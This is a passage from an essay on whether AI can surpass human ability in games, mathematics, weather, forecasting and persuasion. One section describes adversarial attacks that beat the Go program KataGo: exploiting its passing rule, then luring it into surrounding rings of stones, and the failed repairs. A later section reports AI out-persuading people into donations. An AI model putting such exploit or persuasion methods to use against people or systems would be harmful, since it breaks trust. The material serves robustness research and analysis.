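Richard Sutton (2019), who also co-wrote the big world hypothesis, draws on this history in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that building human knowledge into programs helps researchers for a while and then holds them back. General methods that can use more and more computation win in the end, he argues, and search and learning are the two that seem to keep improving however much computation is available. Chess researchers who had worked on human-style understanding were dismayed when Deep Blue won by deep search. Go followed the same course 20 years later, once programs combined search with self-play.

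In a passage discussing Sutton's essay, Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force search fails even in chess. A short calculation supports them. With 30 legal moves at each turn, the next seven turns can go about 2 × 10^10 ways. Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, would need nearly two minutes to examine them all. A machine ten times faster could search less than one turn further ahead in the same time. No machine could have beaten Kasparov that way. Deep Blue instead used alpha-beta pruning to skip useless branches and scored positions by rules that people had written.

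The history of chess fits Sutton's account less neatly than Go's does. For 20 years after 1997, the best chess programs combined enormous searches with a lot of human knowledge. AlphaZero then replaced that knowledge with learning and examined a thousandth as many positions as its opponent.

But the two views are closer than they look. The efficient search that Genewein and colleagues have in mind relies on better estimates of which moves matter and how good a position is. AlphaZero's network learned to make those estimates through a vast amount of computation during training. Sutton wanted people to build methods that discover such shortcuts on their own, not methods that search blindly, and he says explicitly that learning to value positions was important in Go.

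Extra computation helps much less without a good way of valuing positions. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, the best chess program used 100 steps of search to score 6.7 per cent against the weakest Stockfish, and scored 4.7 per cent with 1,600 steps. The difference is within the margin of error, so the extra search may not have hurt, but searching 16 times as much brought no visible benefit. Premise 4 therefore needs a qualification even in chess. More capacity yields better decisions when the program has a method for using it effectively, and people had to invent that method.

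### How far from perfect?

We know that chess can be played much better than people play it, because programs do so. It is harder to find out whether the programs could still get much better.

For positions with few pieces, perfect play is available. A computer can build an endgame table by working backwards:

1. It lists every checkmate with the chosen pieces.
2. It marks every position from which a player can move to one of these as won.
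3. It marks a position as lost if every available move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until nothing changes, counting positions marked as lost along with the checkmates. Whatever remains is a draw.

Such tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, about 4.2 × 10^14 of them. Some of the wins in these tables take hundreds of moves and show no pattern that a grandmaster could follow or explain, so no human could have been expected to find the right moves.

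Even a chess problem with only four pieces can be too hard for people. In *John's Chess Playground*, Tromp shows a problem by al-Suli, a medieval master of an early form of chess, that went unsolved for over a thousand years. Each side has a king and a ferz, a piece that moves one square diagonally. White must capture Black's ferz without losing his own, which takes him 20 moves. Four pieces on 64 squares can form at most 34 million positions, even counting whose turn it is. Even a cheap modern computer can easily check them all.

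However, the tables cover only about one chess position in 10^30, so they can't show how well programs play from the start of a game. Draws offer some indirect evidence. Silver and colleagues report that experts believe perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as it does in draughts and Othello. If so, the 839 draws in 1,000 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish suggest that both were already making few serious mistakes.

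A draw can also hide mistakes, because one player may miss a win that the other has allowed. If perfect play leads to a draw, a player can lose only by making a mistake, so Stockfish must have made a losing mistake in at least 155 of the 1,000 games, and AlphaZero in at least six. These figures date from 2018, and programs have improved since.

By the same reasoning, ratings may be a poor measure of how far programs still are from perfect play. If a program lost one game in ten to a perfect player and drew the rest, the perfect player would score 0.55 and be rated only 35 points higher. She might understand the game far more deeply, but she can only draw against an opponent who makes no losing mistake. The strongest programs could therefore be near the top of the Elo scale for chess and still choose inferior moves in many positions where the mistake doesn't lose the game.

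Hex on a small board has no draws, and Jones could compare his networks directly with perfect play, which they reached. No such comparison exists for full-sized chess and Go, so the best available measure of how far people fall short of perfect play is the lead that programs already have over them. In chess that lead is several hundred rating points, and the gap between people and perfect play can only be larger.

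## Where superhuman game programs fail, and what people learn from them

A program's rating is based on its results against its usual opponents, so it poorly predicts how the program would do against an opponent that had studied its weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by AlphaZero's method and plays far better than any human professional. Their program beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, but it loses to human amateurs.

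### Training a program to beat one opponent

The attacking program also learned by AlphaZero's method, with two changes. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and when it searched ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but didn't look at its internal numbers. The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

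The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the rules for computer Go gave KataGo no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it. The attacker left stones in KataGo's territory, and when KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed too and won. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, but it stopped working once the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change.

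They then trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and this one exploited a misjudgement of the board. A Go player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

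Searching further helps KataGo, but not by much. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best people, the attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined 10 million, over 2,000 times as many, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Examining that many positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

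Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's co-authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the same attack by hand. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program. The attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero. What it had learned was partly specific to KataGo, whereas Pelrine seems to have understood the general idea. Other players have since used the attack against several more top programs.

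No set of Elo ratings can represent these results, because KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon lost nearly all its games against the new versions. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50 per cent more training. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47 per cent of its games against one of the new versions, which examined 4,096 positions per move.

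In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether a more determined effort could make Go programs robust to adversarial attacks. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs are so strong, an attacker can make only legal moves, and even a novice can easily learn to avoid the trap.

They first tested later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. A newly trained attacker with a bigger ring won 56 per cent of games against the version of May 2024, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker beat a slightly older version with an unrelated trick. It got KataGo to give away two stones to set up the recapture of one, which the rule against repeating a position forbids. The network's input marks the recapture as illegal, and the exchange would have been pointless even if it were legal.

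The researchers also had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. They then trained a new attacker that had never met the intermediate defenders, and it won 81 per cent of games against the final defender when that defender searched 512 positions per move. Training the new attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender.

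Finally, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo's is convolutional, and its built-in focus on neighbouring points might make a large ring hard to recognise. They trained a vision transformer, which lacks that focus, to play Go at professional strength, but ring attacks beat it too.

Self-play is therefore a likely cause, though it can't be the whole explanation. A program that misjudges rings plays only opponents that misjudge them in the same way, so training may never correct the mistake. But the defenders in the arms race lost many games to rings and still didn't learn the general rule. The rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them. A person would find them all about equally easy to handle, but each variation was partly a new problem for the network.

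Newer methods find such weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches directly for game situations that a trained program handles badly, without first training an opponent. Repairing the weaknesses is harder. Tseng and colleagues think a robust Go program may be possible but would probably need significant design changes.

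A program can therefore be far better than people on average and still not understand every part of the game. Premise 4 holds for KataGo's average play, because more training and more search made it stronger. But KataGo lacked a concept that amateurs have, and extra capacity made up for this only slowly.

The comparison is a little unfair to the machine, because nobody can keep a grandmaster from changing while they play thousands of games against her and find out how she would reply in any position. Such a test might reveal blind spots as strange as KataGo's. People had also practiced against KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring before a program did.

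### How much practice a program needs

A novice can learn to avoid the ring from a short explanation, while KataGo needed a steady supply of practice games and still didn't learn it fully. The difference in how many examples they need is just as large for learning a whole game. AlphaZero trained on roughly 3 billion chess positions, which would be about 36 million games if each game had 80 turns and each position counted only once.

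A person can't play nearly as many games as AlphaZero did in training. A grandmaster who played ten games a day for 40 years, far more than anyone is likely to manage, would play 146,000. AlphaZero would still have had about 250 times as much practice. It became a much stronger player than the grandmaster, but it learned far less from each game than she would.

She does have help that AlphaZero lacked, because chess books contain the best ideas from centuries of other people's games. Programs have also come to learn from far fewer games. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo's sample efficiency is several orders of magnitude higher than that of earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Part of the gain came from giving the network useful facts about Go, such as which stones an opponent can capture by a common sequence called a ladder.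 Chollet would count those facts as priors, so they don't make KataGo a more intelligent learner by his definition.

### Games with no instructions

A program can practise Go for as long as its owner funds the computing, so strength at Go is a poor measure of how fast it learns. Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 test largely removes that advantage, because the games are unfamiliar and every move counts against the player. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the player's input as a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level of every game with no more actions than a human baseline.

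The organisers drew the baseline from about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the median number of actions among the people who completed a level. It therefore represents an ordinary person who succeeded on the first attempt, and the best players would need fewer actions.

AI models' scores rose from almost nothing to high levels within nine months. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), a news article in *ARC Prize 2026*.

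| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The last two columns differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning between actions. The other harness keeps the reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window. OpenAI had argued for such features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

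The organisers were right to be wary of special software. The Decoder reports that with one hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's designers knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Chollet distinguishes that kind of help from general settings that any customer can use, which he considers fair as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

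ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models with each other, and 62.7 per cent is the right figure for that. For comparing models with people, 99.9 per cent seems fairer, because the human testers, though they had no scratch pad, did not have their reasoning erased after every move.

Astra's results also bear on Towell's point that a notebook can't replace what one holds in mind. With only its notes, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Once it could keep its reasoning, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting. Keeping its earlier reasoning helped much more than reasoning longer about each move. Astra's notes were good, written in a compact notation it had made up for each game, but they still left out something it needed.

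### What the scores do to Chollet's claim

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Chollet had remarked that models get lost in unfamiliar games while people don't. That was a fair description of the models of early 2026, but it no longer describes the best ones on this test.

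An ideal player would need no more actions than Astra did, so the median person uses at least about twice as many as necessary. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in general are close to the best possible efficiency. But Chollet's claim was about smart humans, and the baseline doesn't show how few actions the best testers needed.

His stronger defence is that the test counts only experience within the game, while his definition also divides by everything the learner knew and had practised beforehand. A language model has had a great deal of prior training. The format of ARC-AGI-3 became public in March, so companies could have trained later models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence of this from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor,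 Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this type, but his test can't show whether Anthropic did this, and the ARC Prize team attributes the gain to better reasoning. People also have prior experience, including years of handling objects and, for many, playing video games. Nobody has a common unit for measuring the experience of people and machines, so Chollet's full ratio remains unmeasured. He may still be right that people learn more from less, but ARC-AGI-3 is no longer good evidence for it.

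The test also does not show that machines can now learn anything a person can. ARC Prize declines to call Astra an AGI because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Faisal reports that a successor planned for early 2027 will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

### Can people understand what machines find?

Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything that has an explanation would be harder to defend if machines kept finding things nobody could learn from them. The ring attack supports his claim. A program discovered it through extensive computation, and a person then worked out the idea from game records and applied it more widely than the program could. Astra's notes are also readable with some effort. One of its plans includes the instruction "shorten 8 to 1", where the 8 stands for a coloured mechanism on the screen.

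However, people did manage to understand both examples, and things they haven't understood are harder to recognise. Astra scored highest when it could keep its reasoning, which ARC Prize can't see. If OpenAI published that reasoning, people might or might not find it easy to follow.

Grandmasters find no pattern in the long wins in chess endgame tables, but there may be no pattern to find. If a winning line can't be compressed, a machine that stores it understands it no better than a person who looks it up, so the line is not evidence of a concept beyond human reach. To count against Deutsch, a machine would need a short, general idea that it could apply to new positions and that people could not learn even with good teaching and plenty of time.

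Researchers can look for such ideas by studying how people's play changes after they train with a program, but they need a way to judge the moves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo to measure the tension in a game. It adds trial moves to a position and records the variation in KataGo's forecast of who will own each part of the board. The overall pattern stays much the same whether KataGo examines 20 positions or 200. This suggests that random error is small, but KataGo can still be wrong after a much longer search, as it was about rings after searching 10 million positions. If players come to agree with KataGo more often, they have probably learned something from it, since it is usually right. But agreement alone can't show whether they understood the reason for a move or memorised it, and where KataGo is wrong, a player with a better understanding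 would agree with it less often.

Even a perfect teaching experiment would not settle whether human understanding is universal. A player who learned a machine's idea and used it correctly in new positions would show only that she could understand that idea, and researchers would naturally begin with the ideas that looked easiest to teach. If she failed, the lessons might have been poor or too short, and Deutsch's claim allows unlimited time.

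Learning an idea is also much easier than finding it. Go players had been able to run KataGo at home for about three years before a program discovered the ring attack. Pelrine then learned the attack from game records alone.

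## Whether the lead in games carries over to the rest of the world

Board games give a learning program several advantages that other tasks often don't:

- Exact rules determine what every move does.
- Simulation is cheap, so the program can see where a move leads before making it.
- Every game ends with a clear score.
- Practice is unlimited, because a lost game costs only computing time.

AlphaZero used all of them. A machine that lacks some of this help may just need longer to learn. Whether it can then do much better than people is a separate question, which depends on how far human performance is from the best possible.

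Machines can take much longer to improve when practice is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compare self-driving cars with the game-playing program AlphaZero. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which engineers used to improve the cars again. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in a few hours, but the cars have needed more than two decades. Engineers could expand road testing only gradually because a mistake can kill someone.

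A misleading score can do more harm than one that takes a long time to get. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it could partly rely on a diagnosis the doctor had already made. Chess programs don't have this problem, because a practice game follows the same rules as a real one.

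The table gives a rough comparison of five kinds of task.

| | Exact rules | Cheap simulation | Clear score | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlimited |
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a complete formal proof | Nearly unlimited |
| Weather | Good approximations | For a week or two ahead | Yes, within days | Decades of records |
| Elections and wars | No | No | Yes, after months or years | A few dozen elections a year |
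| Persuasion | No | Only with stand-ins for people | For immediate effects | Needs willing people |

### Mathematics

Mathematics is the field most like a game. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean either accepts the proof or rejects it, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. A failed attempt uses only computing time, and a program can train on as many statements as anyone can generate. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out.

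The best controlled test so far uses problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still unsolved in his online catalogue for their importance and difficulty. Five AI models each attempted every problem once, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem. To succeed, a model had to produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepted.

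GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, in 15 hours for $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Two out of 68 is a low score, but every mathematician who had tried these problems before August 2026 had failed. The test can't compare machines with people as a chess match does, because it includes only problems that people hadn't solved, and nobody knows how many hours they had spent trying.

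Astra solved three more problems, for a total of five, in less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, so nearly all the money went on failures. Astra made 172 attempts at most of the remaining problems without solving any.

The test may also understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite.

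By 29 October, people and machines together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A newer OpenAI model produced many of the solutions. Astra's low score in September was therefore a poor measure of how hard the problems were for AI in general.

### Hundreds of proofs to check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by this newer model, which it hadn't yet released to the public. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. If each group settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9 per cent.

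OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. The company revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports.

About 42 per cent of OpenAI's main results had Lean proofs by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single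 AI agent. Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself, rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked, Infobae reports. If the mathematicians are right, the model can set its own challenges, much as in self-play. But Lean can't be used to judge whether a theorem is interesting, whereas the rules of Go determine whether a challenge was worth winning.

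A valid Lean proof may not verify the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper's argument. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

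The strongest evidence came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, the company's AI model. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library checked the 17-million-line Lean version with several independent programs and certified it the next day.

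Narayanan and Kapoor could count this as a success for a person working with AI, a team they think machines can't usefully be said to surpass. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach. But he said Claude often outpaced him and made technical advances beyond his command of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A human teamed with a chess program is in a similar position.

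The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof. The proof could become a test of Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything that has an explanation, but a few weeks is far too little time to judge. Mathematicians accepted the result before they understood it because they had a reliable way to score it. In most other subjects, people would have to understand the argument before accepting the result.

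### Weather and errors that double

Weather forecasters have good approximations to the rules, because physicists know the equations for moving air. They can also score each forecast clearly once the weather arrives. They can't rerun a week with different winds, but they have decades of records to learn from. Their main problem is chaos, the rapid growth of small errors.

Suppose the error in a forecast starts at e and doubles every d days, and the forecast is useful until the error reaches E. It then stays useful for

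T = d × log₂(E/e) days.

If errors double every two days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it by about 20 days, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Extending it by another 20 days would require another thousandfold increase in precision.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) demonstrates this with a simple rule, repeatedly squaring a number and subtracting 1.9. Starting from 0.5, it gives −1.65, then about 0.82, then about −1.22, and the numbers keep jumping around without repeating. A second run that starts from 0.5000000001 stays close to the first for about 44 steps, after which the two are completely different. By step 49, the prediction is off by more than half. Making the starting value a million times more accurate delays this only to step 74.

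The paper concludes that a machine with vastly more knowledge may be only slightly better than people at predicting the future. The calculation supports part of this, because it shows that extra precision extends predictions only a little and that the limit applies to every predictor. But it doesn't show how close people are to that limit now. A forecaster who measures badly or uses the wrong equations could be far below it.

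Real weather may be less forgiving than the simple rule. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as a storm system. Suppose an error needs six days to spread from medium-sized features to the largest, and each step further down in size takes 60 per cent as long as the step above it. Even an error in the tiniest eddy would then reach the largest storms in

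6 + 3.6 + 2.16 + … = 15 days.

If instruments could confine the error to features five steps down, forecasts would reach about 13.8 days ahead. All further improvements together would add only 1.2 days. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit for real local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however good the data.

Machine learning has brought forecasts closer to this limit without removing it. Since 2023, programs such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on about 40 years of weather records, have beaten the best conventional forecasts on most measures up to ten days ahead. They take about a minute on one chip, whereas the conventional method needs a supercomputer. If useful forecasts now reach about ten days, even a perfect machine could extend them by only five or six days, though it could still make tomorrow's forecast more accurate.

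Weather forecasting is a good example of a task with a ceiling, but it doesn't show that people come near that ceiling by themselves. Forecasters have relied on computers to do the calculations for decades and would do far worse without them, so the high standard of "human" forecasting is mostly due to machines.

Many decisions also don't need a precise forecast. In the squaring example, anyone can predict that the number will stay between −2 and 2, and better measurement barely improves that prediction. A farmer who can't know whether it will rain on 20 July can still install irrigation. A driver in a gusty wind keeps correcting the steering without predicting the gusts. In such cases, whoever reacts fastest has the advantage, and a machine can easily react faster than a person.

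### Elections, wars and forecasting tournaments

Political forecasting has only one of the advantages of games, a clear score, and the score comes slowly. Nobody has exact rules for how an election unfolds or can replay one at will. If each of about 200 countries holds a national election every four years, a program has about 50 a year to learn from. At that rate, it would take hundreds of thousands of years to hold as many elections as AlphaZero played games of chess.

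Machines can also learn from other kinds of events and from what people have written about politics. They can practise on past questions, as long as the answers aren't in their training data. This is much less practice than a chess program gets, but human forecasters get even less.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better at forecasting than trained forecasters, especially teams of them. In September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which participants give probabilities for real events. The win is consistent with their prediction, because even if human performance is close to the limit, a machine should be able to match the best people and could then come first by luck. But it makes it harder to argue that political judgement needs something machines lack.

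Even a clear lead over every individual wouldn't be enough, because teams have a mathematical advantage. With the squared-error score, where lower is better, the error of an average forecast equals

the average of the individual errors − the variance of the forecasts.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5, another gives it 0.9, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. Their average forecast is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. The improvement of 0.04 equals the variance of the two forecasts. Averaging therefore helps more when forecasters disagree more, as long as the extra disagreement doesn't come from worse forecasts.

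An owner of AI systems can average forecasts too. But copies of one model tend to give similar answers, so averaging their forecasts improves accuracy less than averaging forecasts from people who have read different things and reason differently. Combining forecasts from different models, or from both people and models, might work better.

The best test would compare AI with the average forecast of a trained team on geopolitical questions that both answered at the same time. It would need hundreds of questions, because a small lead on fewer could easily be luck. A machine that kept winning such contests by a clear margin would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. One cup counts against an older idea that machines are good only at closed worlds with fixed rules, but it can't refute their prediction.

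### Can a donation be against someone's interest?

Persuasion gives faster feedback than politics, since a researcher can find out at once whether someone has changed her mind or handed over money. But nobody can work out how persuasive the best possible conversation would be, so researchers can only compare one persuader with another.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with skilled persuaders in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

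The experiment avoids two of the usual objections, because the machines competed with skilled persuaders, not ordinary members of the public, and the donors gave up something real. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about getting people to act against their own self-interest, and they had already discounted an experiment with charity donations because people often give voluntarily.

Whether a donation counts as acting against self-interest depends on what self-interest means. In a narrow sense, anyone who gives money away and gets nothing back has acted against it. In a broader sense, someone who cares about sick children has an interest in helping them, so a gift to a children's hospital may serve her interests. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to mean the broader sense, which is reasonable. But it can't include everything people choose, because then nobody could act against their interests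 and the prediction could never be wrong.

Researchers could separate the cases by contacting donors a month later and offering the money back. If most of them declined, the AI had probably helped them do something they valued. If many accepted, it had got them to do something they regretted. Waiting a month would also test whether the effect lasts, which matters a lot for politics and fraud.

We can learn little from the ratio alone about how easily people are persuaded. If canvassers persuade two people in a hundred and a machine persuades six, the machine is three times as effective but still fails to persuade 94. That advantage would be valuable to a charity that talks to a million people, but it would not give the charity the power to make anyone do anything.

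Still, Narayanan and Kapoor based their prediction on the broader idea that people are already close to the limit in tasks like this. That can't be true of professional canvassers on the donation task, because a machine did almost three times as well. The machine's lead might come from patience or quick recall of facts, but a charity that wants to raise more money would have little reason to discount those advantages.

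### When more thinking runs out of facts

Philosophers and scientists who doubt that AI will become overwhelmingly powerful often argue that it will be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of reasoning ability. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) accepts that more computation greatly improves performance in chess, coding and theorem proving. But he argues that most decisions involve people, markets or ecosystems, whose behaviour is uncertain, and that better reasoning about them brings diminishing returns because reliable information is limited.

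For example, if 1,000 randomly chosen voters answer a poll question, the result has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A cleverer analyst with only those answers can't shrink that margin. Halving it requires interviewing 4,000 people.

Heylighen thinks AI will run into this limit because its recent progress came from absorbing what people had already written. People spent thousands of years observing the world and condensing it into concepts, which a language model could learn from text in a few months. This gain happens only once, and from then on new knowledge has to come from experiments and instruments. A system that merely rewrites its own program learns nothing new about the outside world.

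This is a strong argument against an AI that reaches complete knowledge by thinking alone, but a weaker one for the claim that people are near the limit of what any intelligence can do. Heylighen gives the example of crime, where statistics can show where and when crimes are likely, but no system could predict which person will commit which crime at what moment, because nobody has reliable data on everyone's feelings and circumstances. That is surely true, but the police can't predict this either, so the example doesn't show whether a machine could predict crime better than they do.

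The analyst could also combine the poll with earlier polls, census records and local election results, which would reduce her margin of error without another interview. AlphaFold extracted far more from existing data on protein structures than researchers had, and Heylighen himself expects neural networks to find patterns that people have missed, such as the molecular factors behind different cancers. How much is left to find in existing data probably varies greatly between subjects.

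Heylighen also says that no independent AI system can gather meaningful data as well as people can with their instruments. He gives good reasons why gathering data takes more than computation, since someone has to decide what to look for and then go and look. But a machine could control a telescope or a laboratory robot. It would still have to wait for results, so faster thinking would not make a five-year trial much shorter, but it could run many experiments at once and choose them better.

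He also cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions even with plenty of computation. The finding fits his view, but it rests on two case studies. The study also concerns research on AI, where much of the work takes place on computers and data are relatively easy to produce. The agents may therefore have struggled because they judged poorly what was worth doing, which better training might improve.

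Heylighen also calculates that a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possibilities, more than any computer could examine. He concludes that no machine can find the best action for an open-ended goal such as removing every possible obstacle. That may be true, but a machine can beat people without coming anywhere near the best possible action. Superhuman chess programs never examine all possible games, and language models don't compare all possible answers. As Heylighen explains, a network learns which continuations are worth considering.

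### Small advantages over a long time

A related argument is that a better mind gains little from looking further ahead, because the number of possible futures grows so quickly. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* tested this with the chess program Stockfish. The program played itself for 20 moves to produce 100 different starting positions, then searched ahead from each one repeatedly, examining more positions each time. At first, more search often changed the choice of move. Beyond about half a million positions, doubling the search changed the choice only about 5 per cent of the time. Searching a billion positions was no more likely to produce one of the three best moves than searching 8 million.

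The test had an obvious weakness. The "best" moves were the ones the same program, Stockfish, ranked highest after searching 17 billion positions, so the test couldn't detect moves that Stockfish undervalues however long it searches. But let's assume the result is right. According to the paper itself, a player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 per cent of games.

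That agrees well with the ratings in Thompson and colleagues' data. A gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power is about 73 points for each doubling, which gives an expected score of 0.60 against the unimproved program. So changing one move in 20 is enough to win matches, even though so small a change looks like a sign that search has stopped helping. Chess players make dozens of moves in a game, and a single better move may decide it.

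Small advantages can add up outside games too. Suppose a trader wins 52 per cent of her bets, all the same size and at even odds. After one bet she is hardly better off than someone who tosses a coin. After 1,000 independent bets she has about a 90 per cent chance of being ahead, and after 10,000 she is almost certain to be. The paper accepts this point and gives the example of high-speed trading, where a program that could predict prices five seconds before its rivals could dominate the market. It adds that an accountant who finds 3 per cent more in tax savings would get the job.

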